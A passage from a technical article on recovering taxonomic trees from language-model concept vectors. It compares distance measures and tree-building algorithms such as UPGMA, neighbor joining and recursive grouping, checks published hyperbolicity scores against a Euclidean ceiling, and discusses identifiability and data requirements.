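| 6 | 0.001 | 3.93 | 7.41 |

The squared distance barely separates words four steps apart from words six steps apart. Taking the logarithm of the similarity restores the spacing, but it also magnifies errors in small similarities, so the additive distance becomes unreliable first for distant pairs. If each measured similarity had a normally distributed error with the same spread as the cosines of random directions in 2,048 dimensions, about 37% of pairs four steps apart would have a negative similarity, and their logarithms would be undefined.

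Continuous traits can produce the same exponential curve as the two-state traits in the previous section. In an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a trait drifts at random but is also pulled back towards a central value. After a time *t*, its deviation from the centre is exp(−β*t*) times its earlier deviation, plus independent noise. If the process is stationary, so that the trait's variance stays constant, two species at times *t*₁ and *t*₂ from their common ancestor have a correlation of exp(−β*t*₁) × exp(−β*t*₂) = exp(−β*d*), where *d* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ is the length of the path between them. On short paths, 1 − exp(−β*d*) is close to β*d*, and the process resembles Brownian motion. The two theories of concept geometry therefore give similar distances for close relatives but different distances for distant ones.

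Statisticians use the logarithm in a more general form, the information distance:

$$d(a,b)=-\log\lvert\mathrm{corr}(a,b)\rvert.$$

If jointly normal variables depend on one another only along the branches of a tree, the correlation between any two of them is the product of the correlations along the path connecting them. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so a distance based on the logarithm of the correlation adds up along the path, even if correlation falls faster on some branches than on others. *Scalable Latent Tree Model and its Application to Health Analytics* (Huang, Niranjan and colleagues, 2014) extended this distance to vector variables and used it to arrange diseases in a tree according to how often they occur in the same patients.

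To use this distance for concepts, researchers have to choose what to use in place of patients. They could treat the coordinates of an activation as repeated measurements, which gives one correlation for each pair of concept vectors. Or they could put every concept into the same set of prompts and treat each prompt as one patient. Huang and colleagues' version for vectors then applies, but it divides by determinants that are zero when there are fewer prompts than coordinates. A model with 2,048 coordinates would need at least 2,048 prompts, unless the activations were first reduced to fewer coordinates.

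Activations also may not follow a normal distribution. Song, Liu and colleagues (2014) write in *Nonparametric Latent Tree Graphical Models* that it is unclear how to define an additive distance for continuous variables in general. They propose one that compares the variables after a nonlinear transformation, and assume that the tree's hidden nodes take a limited number of discrete values. This assumption would suit an internal node such as "bird or fish" better than one whose value is a continuous vector.

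### One tree, three distances

An example with invented branch lengths shows how much the choice of distance matters. The true tree again separates penguin and sparrow from eel and trout. The branches of penguin and eel have length 2, while those of sparrow and trout, and the middle branch, have length 0.1. The additive distance *d* is then 4.1 between penguin and eel and 0.3 between sparrow and trout. The next table gives the sums for the three pairings under *d*, √*d* and 1 − exp(−*d*). √*d* is the ordinary Euclidean distance in the first theory, and 1 − exp(−*d*) is proportional to the squared Euclidean distance in the second.

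| Pairing | *d* | √*d* | 1 − exp(−*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin with sparrow, eel with trout (true) | **4.2** | 2.90 | 1.76 |
| Penguin with eel, sparrow with trout | 4.4 | **2.57** | **1.24** |
| Penguin with trout, sparrow with eel | 4.4 | 2.97 | 1.78 |

Only the additive distance gives the true pairing the smallest sum. The other two measures pair penguin with eel because they compress long distances more than short ones. The true pairing adds two medium distances of 2.1 each, while the wrong one adds a very long distance and a very short one, so compression shrinks the wrong total more.

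With the same outer branches, both distances give the right tree if the middle branch is long enough, above about 0.43 for the square root and about 1.23 for the saturating distance. A poor choice of distance can therefore recover broad, well-separated groups correctly while getting the finer ones wrong. Nothing in the example is random, so averaging over more prompts would not correct the error.

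### Centring, whitening and very large coordinates

Neither theory allows for coordinates much larger than the rest. Earlier researchers found such outlier dimensions in language models and linked them to word frequency, as Yang and colleagues recount. Suppose one of 2,048 independent coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate would supply 83% of the average squared distance. Under Brownian motion, the squared distance would still be additive on average, but its typical error would rise from about 3% to about 117%, as if the model had one or two coordinates instead of 2,048.

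A dominant coordinate can also make concepts falsely appear to form a tree. The concepts then lie almost on a line, so their ordinary distances nearly pass the four-point test. This could happen with minute, hour, day and year. The resulting "tree" would only list the concepts in order of that coordinate, which might reflect how common the words are.

Vectors can also all point in similar directions. Yang and colleagues cite work in which token embeddings cluster in a narrow cone. The usual remedy is centring, which means subtracting an average vector from every vector. Centring doesn't change Euclidean distances, because the subtracted vector cancels out, but it can change cosines greatly. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0, but adding to both a vector of length 10 that is perpendicular to each raises the cosine to 0.99. Without centring, the logarithmic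 distance between the resulting vectors would be close to 0, as if they were nearly identical.

The result also depends on which average is subtracted. Under the second theory, the four animals of the last example have similarities of exp(−*d*). If we centre them on their own average and then apply the information distance, the sums become 1.41 for the true pairing, 2.31 for penguin with eel and 1.33 for penguin with trout. The smallest sum now gives the remaining wrong tree. Centring on so few items makes most of their correlations negative, and because the formula takes absolute values, strongly opposed vectors get the small distances of close relatives. Averaging over a large, varied vocabulary avoids most of this problem.

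Whitening rescales the space as well as centring it, so in the example with one huge coordinate, it would restore the contribution of the other 2,047. But it can also remove the signal. In Nava and Wyart's theory, the broadest split in a taxonomy produces one of the directions with the most variation, and whitening shrinks those directions most. If researchers compute the whitening from the concepts themselves, and there are fewer concepts than coordinates, all the concepts generally end up equally far apart. Every set of four then forms a star, and the tree is lost. Park and colleagues avoided this by computing the whitening from Gemma 2B's whole vocabulary.

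### Published scores of tree-likeness

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* is the largest survey of the normalised four-point score, with 818,904 measurements from ten open-weight models of the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each measurement covers the tokens of one prompt at one layer. The team sampled 2,000 sets of four tokens from prompts about mathematics, programming, common sense and truthfulness. With the largest distance in each set called its diameter, the score is

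$$\delta_{\text{rel}}=\frac{\text{largest sum}-\text{second-largest sum}}{2\times\text{diameter}}.$$

For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the median score in the middle layers was 0.995 or 0.996, depending on the type of prompt. In the final layer, medians across the models ranged from 0.405 to 0.694. The team concludes that middle layers are far from tree-like and that final layers are more tree-like. On programming prompts, a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised in programming scored 0.438, compared with 0.676 for the base version.

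These values are impossible for the statistic as defined. The team used Euclidean distances, and the geometry of Euclidean space sets a much lower ceiling. Let *p* and *q* be the two distances in the pairing with the largest sum, with *p* the larger, and let *M* be the second-largest sum. Ptolemy's inequality, which *A note on generalized four-point inequality* (2024) states for every space with an inner product, says that *pq* is at most the sum of two products, one from each of the other pairings. Each of these pairings has a sum of at most *M*, so its product is at most *M*²/4, and therefore *pq* ≤ *M*²/2. The triangle inequality adds that *M* is at least *p*. Under these two limits, the gap *p* + *q* − *M* is greatest when *q* equals *p*, and it is then at most (2 − √2)*p*. Since *p* cannot exceed the diameter,

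$$\delta_{\text{rel}}\le 1-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx 0.293.$$

The corners of a square reach this limit exactly, and adding dimensions does not raise it. *Characterizing Hyperbolicity in Graphs* (2026) proves that the hyperbolic plane has the same limit, which four points approach as they move closer together.

Some researchers double the statistic so that it can range from 0 to 1 for distances in general, which raises the maximum for Euclidean distances to 0.586. The atlas's middle layers and its highest final-layer values exceed even that. The paper links to no code, and no correction appears to have been published, so its comparisons between layers and between models can't be used as evidence about trees until the team explains how it obtained the numbers. The paper also reports that using "centered-L2" distances widened the gap between the two versions of Qwen on generated code from 0.254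 to 0.287. It does not define "centered-L2", and subtracting the same vector from every token would not have changed any Euclidean distance.

Other published scores do not exceed the ceiling. *Enhancing LLM Complex Reasoning Capability through Hyperbolic Geometry* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the doubled score for the tokens of arithmetic problems in four Llama and Gemma models, and *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (Hasan, Ahmed and Roy, 2026) reports it for the features of an image network. The table below shows each score as a fraction of the ceiling for its version of the formula, assuming that the image features were also compared by Euclidean distance.

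| Data | Published score | Share of Euclidean ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings, Yang and colleagues | 0.06–0.12 | 10–20% |
| Final-layer activations, Yang and colleagues | 0.23–0.34 | 39–58% |
| Image features, Hasan and colleagues | 0.18–0.31 | 31–53% |
| Final-layer activations, *A Hyperbolicity Atlas* | 0.405–0.694 | 138–237% |
| Middle-layer activations, *A Hyperbolicity Atlas* | 0.995–0.996 | 340% |

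Final-layer activations are around the middle of the scale, which effectively ends at 0.586 for Euclidean distance. Both of these teams nevertheless interpret their scores as strong evidence of tree-like structure because the scores are much closer to 0 than to 1. Yang and colleagues also compare their scores with 0.99 for a sphere, but they measured distance along the sphere's surface, where the Euclidean ceiling does not apply.

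Low scores are also ambiguous. In the four-animal example, the ordinary Euclidean distances select the wrong tree, yet their δ_rel is only 0.017. Four random directions in 2,048 dimensions would score even lower, about 0.007 on average, because they are almost equally far apart and so nearly form a star. A single outlying token can also lower the scores. If most tokens lie within 10 units of one another and one lies 1,000 units away, the large diameter pushes every score below about 0.005, however the other tokens are arranged.

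The same caution applies to *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026), which treats whole language models as taxa and compares their outputs. The average normalised violation was 0.015, but the maximum was 0.12 to 0.16, so some sets of models fit a tree much worse than the average suggests. The average still matters because *Average Gromov hyperbolicity and the Parisi ansatz* (Chatterjee and Sloman, 2019) proves that if it is small enough, some tree approximates the distances for most of the space, though that tree could be a star.

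Dividing the violation by the difference between the largest and smallest sums, instead of by the diameter, would help distinguish a star from a tree with real groups. This ratio is 0 when four taxa fit a tree with a middle branch, and it averages about 0.5 for random directions. It would not catch every error, since it is only 0.17 for the Euclidean distances that wrongly pair penguin with eel. Researchers would also need to compare squared and logarithmic distances on the same concepts, and no one appears to have published this comparison for taxonomic concepts in a language model's activations. Existing scores are for the tokens of a prompt, such as the words and symbols of an arithmetic problem, which have no taxonomy to recover.

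## Building a tree from a table of distances

Once researchers have chosen a distance, they still need an algorithm to turn the table of distances into a tree. Take again the four animals of the previous example, where penguin and eel have branches of length 2, while sparrow's branch, trout's branch and the middle branch all have length 0.1. The additive distances and row sums are:

| | penguin | sparrow | eel | trout | Row sum |
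|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **penguin** | 0 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 8.4 |
| **sparrow** | 2.1 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| **eel** | 4.1 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| **trout** | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0 | 4.6 |

These distances contain no errors, and they fit only the tree that pairs penguin with sparrow and eel with trout.

### Average-linkage clustering

Biologists call average-linkage clustering UPGMA, for "unweighted pair group method with arithmetic mean". At each step, it merges the two clusters *A* and *B* with the smallest average distance, which Draganov and Skiena (2024), in *The Shape of Word Embeddings*, write as

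$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}d(a,b).$$

The smallest distance in the table is 0.3, so UPGMA first merges sparrow with trout and places their common node at half that distance, a height of 0.15. Penguin and eel are now each 2.15 from the new cluster and 4.1 from each other, so the algorithm picks one of them arbitrarily to add next. If it adds penguin at a height of 1.075, eel joins last at 1.4. The finished tree does not group the two birds together or the two fish together.

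The mistake again comes from treating every leaf as equally far from the root. UPGMA does this by placing each node at half the distance between the clusters below it. With two long and two short branches arranged like this, the first merge is wrong whenever the long branches exceed the short ones by more than the length of the middle branch. UPGMA is therefore most likely to get fine distinctions wrong, because their middle branches are short.

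### Neighbor joining

Neighbor joining, which Saitou and Nei published in 1987, corrects each distance for how far the two taxa are from everything else. With *n* taxa and *r*(*i*) as the sum of row *i*, it joins the pair with the smallest value of

$$Q(i,j)=(n-2)\,d(i,j)-r(i)-r(j).$$

For the four animals, *n* − 2 is 2, and the scores are:

| Pair | Distance | Row sums added | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
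| Penguin and sparrow | 2.1 | 13.0 | **−8.8** |
| Eel and trout | 2.1 | 13.0 | **−8.8** |
| Penguin and trout | 2.2 | 13.0 | −8.6 |
| Sparrow and eel | 2.2 | 13.0 | −8.6 |
| Penguin and eel | 4.1 | 16.8 | −8.6 |
| Sparrow and trout | 0.3 | 9.2 | −8.6 |

The two true pairs have the lowest score. Sparrow and trout lose their advantage because they are close to everything.

Suppose the algorithm joins penguin (*i*) with sparrow (*j*) at a new node *u*. It calculates the length of penguin's branch, and then the distance from *u* to every remaining taxon *k*, as

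$$d(i,u)=\frac{d(i,j)}{2}+\frac{r(i)-r(j)}{2(n-2)},\qquad d(u,k)=\frac{d(i,k)+d(j,k)-d(i,j)}{2}.$$

Penguin's branch length is 1.05 + 0.95 = 2, which leaves 0.1 for sparrow. The new node is 2.1 from eel and 0.2 from trout. Only three items remain, and a tree of three items has only one possible topology. The branch lengths are 0.1 for the new node, 2 for eel and 0.1 for trout, so the algorithm has recovered the whole tree.

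Mihaescu, Levy and Pachter, in *Why neighbor-joining works*, explain the formula through sets of four taxa. For a candidate pair *i*, *j* and two other taxa *k*, *l*, they compute

$$w(ij{:}kl)=\tfrac12\big(d(i,k)+d(i,l)+d(j,k)+d(j,l)\big)-d(i,j)-d(k,l).$$

If the tree separates *i* and *j* from *k* and *l*, *w* equals twice the length of the branch between the two pairs. In the example, *w* is 0.2 for the true pairing and −0.1 for each of the others. The pair with the smallest *Q* also has the largest total of *w* over all choices of *k* and *l*. The outer branches cancel out of *w*, so their lengths do not affect which pair the algorithm joins.

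Adding the same amount to all of one taxon's distances doesn't change the topology that neighbor joining finds. This matters for concept vectors because a rare word's vector may be longer than others for reasons unrelated to taxonomy. If the extra component is perpendicular to all the other vectors, it raises each of the word's squared distances equally, so neighbor joining still finds the same tree. UPGMA might move the word to another group. The distances must be squared because the same component would raise ordinary Euclidean distances by unequal amounts.

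Neighbor joining cannot correct for a badly chosen distance. Mihaescu and colleagues prove that on four taxa it always selects the pairing with the smallest sum of distances, so from the ordinary Euclidean distances between the same four animals, it would pair penguin with eel.

It also returns an unrooted tree, whereas UPGMA supplies a root. *Siamese networks for Poincaré embeddings and the reconstruction of evolutionary trees* (Carvallo, Bocaccio and colleagues, 2024) uses midpoint rooting to avoid outside knowledge. This method puts the root halfway along the longest path between leaves. In the example, that path runs from penguin to eel, and its midpoint falls on the middle branch, between birds and fish. But if penguin's branch were 2.3 instead of 2, the midpoint would fall on penguin's branch, and the first division would separate penguin from the other three animals. Midpoint rooting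 therefore still makes a weaker version of UPGMA's assumption, because it needs the two most distant leaves to be about equally far from the root. Rooting with an outgroup such as oak avoids this requirement.

### How much error neighbor joining tolerates

Atteson proved in 1999 that neighbor joining finds the correct topology if the error in every distance is less than half the length of the shortest branch. For the four animals, that limit is 0.05. The true pairing has a sum of 4.2 and the others have sums of 4.4, so errors of 0.05 in four distances could bring the true sum and a wrong one both to 4.3.

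This is a strict requirement, since 0.05 is only about 1.2% of the distance between penguin and eel. Suppose the animals' vectors had 2,048 independent coordinates that followed Brownian motion along the tree. The estimated squared distance between penguin and eel would miss its expected value by more than 0.05 about 70% of the time. Neighbor joining would still find the right tree about 98% of the time, because the true pairing only has to have the smallest sum. Real coordinates are not independent, so the actual success rate would probably be lower.

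Mihaescu and colleagues give a more extreme example, with five taxa and a shortest branch of 1. They change one distance from 6 to 3, an error six times Atteson's limit. One set of four taxa now gives the wrong split, but neighbor joining still recovers the tree because it combines evidence from all the sets. They prove that with up to seven taxa, neighbor joining succeeds whenever every set of four gives the right split. For eight taxa, they construct a table on which neighbor joining fails even though every set of four gives the right split.

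Another of their theorems is more useful for a taxonomy, where some groups are much more distinct than others. If every error in the distances is below a quarter of some length, the reconstructed tree contains every true split whose branch is at least that long. The tree can therefore separate plants from animals correctly, if the branch between them is long, even when the errors cause it to group bird species wrongly.

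### When "bird" is one of the taxa

Suppose the table also includes bird, whose vector sits where the penguin and sparrow branches meet. Its distances are then 2 to penguin, 0.1 to sparrow, 2.1 to eel and 0.2 to trout.

Neighbor joining first pairs eel with trout, which is correct. It then gives equal scores to joining bird with penguin, bird with sparrow, or penguin with sparrow. Whichever pair it joins, it makes bird a leaf on a zero-length branch and adds a zero-length internal branch. With noisy data, these zeros become small numbers, and an arbitrary choice can look like a finding that penguins are closer to birds than sparrows are.

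The same problem arises when a concept has more than two children, as most broad categories do. Song and colleagues note that neighbor joining is guaranteed to recover a tree only if every split has two branches, while recursive grouping can recover trees with any number of branches at each split.

Choi, Tan and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models*, designed recursive grouping to allow observed items at internal nodes. For two items *i* and *j*, it computes the difference in their distances to each other item *k*:

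$$\Phi_{ijk}=d(i,k)-d(j,k).$$

If this difference equals *d*(*i*, *j*) for every *k*, then *i* is a leaf and *j* is its parent, because every path from *i* passes through *j*. If the difference is the same for every *k* but lies strictly between −*d*(*i*, *j*) and *d*(*i*, *j*), then *i* and *j* are leaves with the same parent. With bird in the table, the tests give:

| *i* and *j* | Φ for the three other items | *d*(*i*, *j*) | Result |
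|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin and bird | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | Bird is penguin's parent |
| Sparrow and bird | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | Bird is sparrow's parent |
| Eel and trout | 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 | 2.1 | Siblings |
| Sparrow and trout | −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.3 | Neither |

The algorithm attaches penguin and sparrow to bird. Eel and trout have no observed parent, so it creates a hidden node for them and calculates eel's distance to that node as ½(2.1 + 1.9) = 2. It then repeats the tests on the nodes that still need a parent. Here only bird and the hidden node remain, and it connects them with a branch of length 0.1.

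The resulting tree has no node for animal. A hidden node is detectable only if it has at least three neighbours, and animal would have just two, bird and the fish node. Researchers could recover the animal node by adding the word "animal" to the table or by adding a third kind of animal.

With estimated distances, the differences are never exactly constant. Choi and colleagues therefore accept a small spread and ignore distances above a cutoff, because long distances are less reliable. They also adapt neighbor joining by running it as usual and then shrinking any very short branch between an observed item and a hidden node, so that the item takes the node's place. This makes a very typical member of a category hard to distinguish from the category itself. In their experiments, the threshold was about 0.105, so sparrow's branch of 0.1 would disappear even if "bird" were not in the table. Sparrow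 would then take bird's place in the tree, and penguin would wrongly appear as a kind of sparrow.

### Starting from a spanning tree

Recursive grouping compares every pair of items with every third item, which is slow on large trees. Choi and colleagues' other algorithm, CLGrouping, first finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all observed items with the smallest total length. It then applies recursive grouping or neighbor joining to groups that each consist of an item and the items linked directly to it.

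For the original four animals, the minimum spanning tree is the chain penguin–sparrow–trout–eel. Sparrow's neighbourhood contains penguin, sparrow and trout, and the algorithm inserts a hidden node that joins them. Trout's neighbourhood then contains this new node, trout and eel, and the algorithm joins those with a second hidden node, which gives the correct tree. Like UPGMA, the algorithm begins by linking sparrow with trout, but it uses the link only to decide which items to examine together. Huang and colleagues used the same approach for their tree of diseases, processing the neighbourhoods in parallel and merging the overlapping pieces.

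Choi and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data from three trees, with 200 runs for each. On a tree with 80 observed items around two hidden nodes, recursive grouping was the most accurate, and it recovered the exact structure in every run with 1,000 samples. On a caterpillar tree, in which 80 leaves branch off one after another from a long path, CLGrouping did much better than recursive grouping, and neighbor joining did particularly poorly.

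The remaining tree was the most like a taxonomy, with an observed root, 80 leaves and two hidden layers between them. It was hard to recover with any of the methods. CLGrouping with neighbor joining recovered the exact tree most often, while CLGrouping with recursive grouping came closest on average. Neighbor joining took about 0.02 seconds on this tree, and recursive grouping took about 8 seconds.

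The team also built trees of 100 words from 16,242 newsgroup posts, using only which words appeared in each post. They fitted each tree to half of the posts and measured how well it predicted the other half. A score closer to zero is better:

| Method | Hidden nodes | Log-likelihood on held-out posts |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor joining | 77 | −116,011 |
| CLGrouping with neighbor joining | 80 | −116,036 |
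| CLGrouping with recursive grouping | 51 | −116,199 |
| Recursive grouping | 8 | −119,181 |
| Spanning tree without hidden nodes | 0 | −120,107 |

Neighbor joining did slightly better than the newer methods here, despite its weaker results in the simulations. Recursive grouping on its own found few hidden nodes and predicted much worse. It was also the weakest method on monthly stock returns, where even the spanning tree without hidden nodes fit better. The method's tests are exact in theory but seem fragile when the data do not come from a tree.

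The word trees also differ from a taxonomy. In one of them, many hidden nodes correspond to topics such as sport, medicine and computing. The word "win" could belong with sport or with Windows software, but a tree can put it in only one place. Since co-occurrence also shapes a language model's vectors, a tree built from activations could group concepts by topic as well as by kind.

Hidden nodes also come without names. In *Unsupervised learning of transcriptional regulatory networks via latent tree graphical models*, Gitter, Huang and colleagues (2016) applied Choi's method to the activity of 1,035 yeast genes and obtained 90 hidden nodes. They matched 51 of these nodes to at least one gene-regulating protein by comparing the genes most correlated with each node to the proteins' known targets. Researchers could label a concept tree in a similar way, by comparing the words below each hidden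 node to WordNet's categories. They would have to build the tree before consulting WordNet, because otherwise a match would be little evidence that the tree is correct.

### Spectral neighbor joining

If similarity falls exponentially with the number of steps, all of these algorithms need its logarithm, which is unreliable for distant pairs. Jaffe, Amsel and colleagues (2020), in *Spectral neighbor joining for reconstruction of latent tree models*, work with the similarities themselves. A similarity of exp(−*d*) multiplies along a path in the same way as *d* adds. For the birds and the fish, the similarities are:

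| | eel | trout |
|---|---|---|
| **penguin** | 0.017 | 0.111 |
| **sparrow** | 0.111 | 0.741 |

Both of sparrow's values are 6.7 times penguin's, because every path from a bird to a fish crosses the same middle branch. A table whose rows are all multiples of one another has rank one. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the similarities between a group and everything outside it have rank one exactly when a single branch separates the group from the rest of the tree. A group made of sparrow and trout does not meet this condition. Sparrow's similarities to penguin and eel are 0.122 and 0.111, while trout's are 0.111 and 0.122, so the two rows are not multiples of each other.

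Because of noise, no table has rank one exactly, so the algorithm computes the table's second-largest singular value, which is zero at rank one and otherwise measures how far the table is from rank one. It merges the pair of groups with the smallest value and repeats until three groups remain. In the example, the value is 0 for the true pairing, 0.012 for sparrow with trout and 0.004 for penguin with trout.

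This approach suits activations because negative similarities cause no special difficulty, and a vector of unusual length only multiplies one row by a constant, which leaves the rank unchanged. But the margins can be very small. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions have cosines of about 0.02, and errors that large could hide the differences between 0, 0.004 and 0.012.

Jaffe and colleagues also prove how much error spectral neighbor joining tolerates. If the similarity across every branch is above about 0.71, the permitted error, measured over the whole table, does not depend on the number of taxa. Neighbor joining's guarantee requires greater accuracy for the most distant pair as the tree gets longer. But Nava and Wyart's fitted curve for WordNet's nouns gives a similarity of only 0.29 per step, which is in the range where spectral neighbor joining also tolerates less error as taxa are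 added.

In simulations with 512 taxa, spectral neighbor joining was much more accurate than neighbor joining on caterpillar trees. Its advantage was smaller on balanced trees, and the two methods performed similarly on small ones. There is therefore little reason to expect a large improvement on a balanced taxonomy of a few dozen concepts, although spectral neighbor joining would still have the advantage of avoiding logarithms.

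### Runs on concept vectors

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published work applying neighbor joining, recursive grouping, CLGrouping or spectral neighbor joining to a language model's concept vectors or to SAE latents. The closest work either applies these methods to a network's vectors for taxa other than concepts, or applies other algorithms to concept vectors.

Carvallo and colleagues trained a network on images made from recordings of six finch species. The training pulled songs of the same species together and pushed songs of different species apart, without using the evolutionary tree. They then measured distances in hyperbolic space, where the room for new branches grows exponentially with distance from the centre, and used neighbor joining to build a tree from them. They also tested the method on artificial images made by five successive black-or-white choices, for which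 they knew the true tree. They present the method as effective on both kinds of data. The training objective sets the same minimum separation between any two species, however closely related they are, so any information about the tree must come from how similar the songs are and how the network processes them.

*Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026) applied neighbor joining to a network's vectors for biological sequences, once with hyperbolic and once with Euclidean distances, and compared the results with a known tree. The hyperbolic version had the lowest error on four of five measures, beating both the Euclidean version and IQ-TREE, a standard likelihood program. IQ-TREE did slightly better on the fifth, the share of four-taxon sets resolved correctly. Because both versions used neighbor joining, the difference between them came from the vectors and distances.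 These were designed for recovering evolutionary trees, whereas a language model's activations are not.

In *Peeling the Matryoshka*, Kim and Joe (2026) use concepts as taxa. They take vectors for concept names from a model built for document search, then train a small probe to represent "is a kind of" as one vector containing another. A directed spanning tree algorithm selects each concept's parent. The method recovers reference taxonomies well, including in a domain whose parent–child links were not used in training. But it needs known links from another domain to train on, and it does not infer concepts missing from its input.

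Other researchers have grouped concepts without using known links between them. *Aligned at the Start* (2024) links each token's embedding to its nearest neighbours and looks for densely connected communities at several scales. The communities match categories such as named entities and numbers, but the method does not estimate branch lengths or test whether a tree fits.

In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) applied hierarchical clustering to 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, using answers from people and from older models such as GPT-3 rather than activations. People's distances agreed closely across three tasks, with one task accounting for 72% to 96% of the variation in another. The models' distances depended much more on the task. If activations depend on the task in the same way, a single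 tree would describe the model's response to one kind of prompt rather than a fixed hierarchy.

A tree may be the wrong structure for SAE latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) points out that the intermediate nodes in a hierarchy of latents are meaningful features, while those in a clustering diagram only mark where branches meet. Recursive grouping could handle this by placing a "bird" latent at an internal node. But a latent may also have several parents, or no connection to the rest of the hierarchy, and none of these algorithms can represent either case.

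## When the true tree can be recovered, and from how much data

The algorithms in the previous section return a tree for any table of distances. For that tree to be the true one, the data must be of a kind that only one tree could have produced, a property called identifiability, and there must be enough data. Mathematicians have proved exact results about both requirements, but the proofs assume a model of how characters arise that activations only partly fit.

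### Conditions under which only one tree fits

In the standard model, a character starts in a random state at the root and may change on each branch as it passes down the tree. The probabilities of change on a branch depend only on the character's state at the top of that branch. Each character is an independent run of this process on the same tree. The simplest version, named after Cavender, Farris and Neyman, is the two-state process described earlier, with both states equally common. If a character flips with probability ε on a branch, its states at the two ends of that branch have a correlation of θ = 1 − 2ε.

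*Phase transitions in Phylogeny* reports that the unrooted topology of this model can be recovered from enough characters if every θ stays away from 0 and 1. At θ = 0 a branch erases all information, and at θ = 1 nothing changes on it, so it has no length. Mike Steel extended the result in 1994 to any number of states. The determinant of each branch's table of change probabilities replaces θ, and it must stay away from 0, 1 and −1. Determinants multiply along a path, so their logarithms, after a correction for how common each state is, give distances that add along the path. The four-point condition then identifies the tree. *The identifiability of tree topology for phylogenetic models* notes that most proofs of identifiability use distances in this way. *Evolutionary Trees and the Ising Model on the Bethe Lattice* also cites Joseph Chang's 1996 work for the fact that different trees always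 produce different distributions at the leaves.

Choi and colleagues take the conditions for their algorithms from Judea Pearl. Two linked nodes may be neither perfectly dependent nor independent, and each hidden node needs at least three neighbours, as the example of the missing animal node showed. If a hidden node has only two neighbours, and its correlations with them are 0.8 and 0.6, the data determine only the product, 0.48. A single branch joining the two neighbours directly could produce the same correlation.

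The hidden nodes must also be of the same kind as the observed ones. Choi and colleagues point out that a single hidden node with 2^*m* states can reproduce any relationship among *m* two-state variables. A star with a 16-state centre could therefore fit any such data on four animals without further branching. Huang and colleagues set a comparable limit for vectors, in which each hidden node takes one of *k* values, each observed vector has at least *k* coordinates, and the average vectors for the *k* values must be linearly independent.

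Even perfect data may leave the root undetermined. In the two-state model, changes along a branch are equally likely in both directions, so moving the root does not alter the distribution of states at the leaves. Mossel notes that this holds for every reversible process that starts in its long-run distribution.

The two theories of concept geometry differ on whether the zero vector can be used to find the root. If each concept is its parent plus a perpendicular refinement, the zero vector can serve as an outgroup. In the earlier example, with animal at (3, 0, 0), bird at (3, 2, 0) and fish at (3, 0, 2), the zero vector's squared distance is 9 to animal and 13 to both bird and fish, so it joins the tree at animal. This works only if the vectors are measured from the right origin. If similarity instead falls exponentially with the number of steps between concepts, all the vectors have the same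 length, so the zero vector can't be used to find the root.

### How the data requirement grows

A simple count gives a lower limit on the number of characters needed to recover the tree. A method can't tell more trees apart than there are possible data sets, and *k* two-state characters on *n* taxa allow 2^(*nk*) data sets. A method therefore needs at least four characters for 26 taxa, which have about 10³⁰ possible trees, and at least ten for 1,000 taxa. Mossel and Steel explain in *How much can evolved characters tell us about the tree* that this limit grows like log *n* for any method.

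Real requirements are higher. Mossel and Steel report that the number of characters must also grow with the inverse square of the shortest branch's length, even for four taxa, so halving that length quadruples the data needed. Branches deep inside the tree pose a separate problem, because the characters observed at the leaves have gone through many further changes since those branches.

Consider a balanced binary tree with *m* levels, where each of the 2^*m* leaves has a correlation of θ^*m* with the root. If we add up the leaves, the root's state shifts the total by about 2^*m* θ^*m*, while random variation is at least about 2^(*m*/2). The squared ratio of signal to noise is therefore at most about

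$$\frac{(2^m\theta^m)^2}{2^m}=(2\theta^2)^m .$$

If 2θ² is above 1, where θ is the correlation across each branch, the leaves retain some information about the root however tall the tree is, but below 1 the leaves of a tall tree contain almost none. The Kesten–Stigum threshold, 2θ² = 1, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 per branch, or a 15% chance of a flip. Spectral neighbor joining's error tolerance also stops depending on the number of taxa above this correlation.

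Mossel proved that the same threshold determines how much data is needed to build the tree. For balanced trees above the threshold, a number of characters proportional to log *n* is enough. His method infers the states of nodes a few levels up by majority vote, treats these nodes as new leaves, and repeats. Below the threshold, every method needs a number of characters that grows at least as fast as a power of *n*. Steel had conjectured that a number proportional to log *n* would be enough above the threshold for trees of any shape. Daskalakis and colleagues proved this for trees whose branch lengths are all multiples of some small unit.

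The problem does not arise in a tree without deep nodes. In a caterpillar tree, every internal node has a leaf next to it, so log *n* characters are enough even below the threshold, if branch lengths stay within fixed limits. A taxonomy is usually much bushier, and so closer to a balanced tree, for which the problem is worst.

### A rough calculation for concepts

No one appears to have applied this threshold to concepts, but the curve that Nava and Wyart fitted to word co-occurrence can be used for a rough estimate. Its decay rate of β = 1.235 gives a correlation of θ = exp(−1.235) ≈ 0.29 per branch, so 2θ² ≈ 0.17, far below the threshold. Each extra level of a balanced binary tree would then multiply the number of characters needed by at least about 1/0.17 ≈ 5.9. Since each level doubles the number of leaves, *n*, the number of characters needed would grow roughly as *n*^2.6.

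These growth rates apply to large trees, but the effect already appears with four concepts. Suppose that a model's 2,048 coordinates were independent characters, so that each measured correlation had a random error of about 1/√2048 ≈ 0.022. A method that chooses the pairing with the largest total correlation would then perform as follows:

| True pairs | Steps within and between pairs | Correlation within and between pairs | Chance of the right pairing |
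|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin with sparrow, eel with trout | 2 and 4 | 0.085 and 0.007 | 99.9% |
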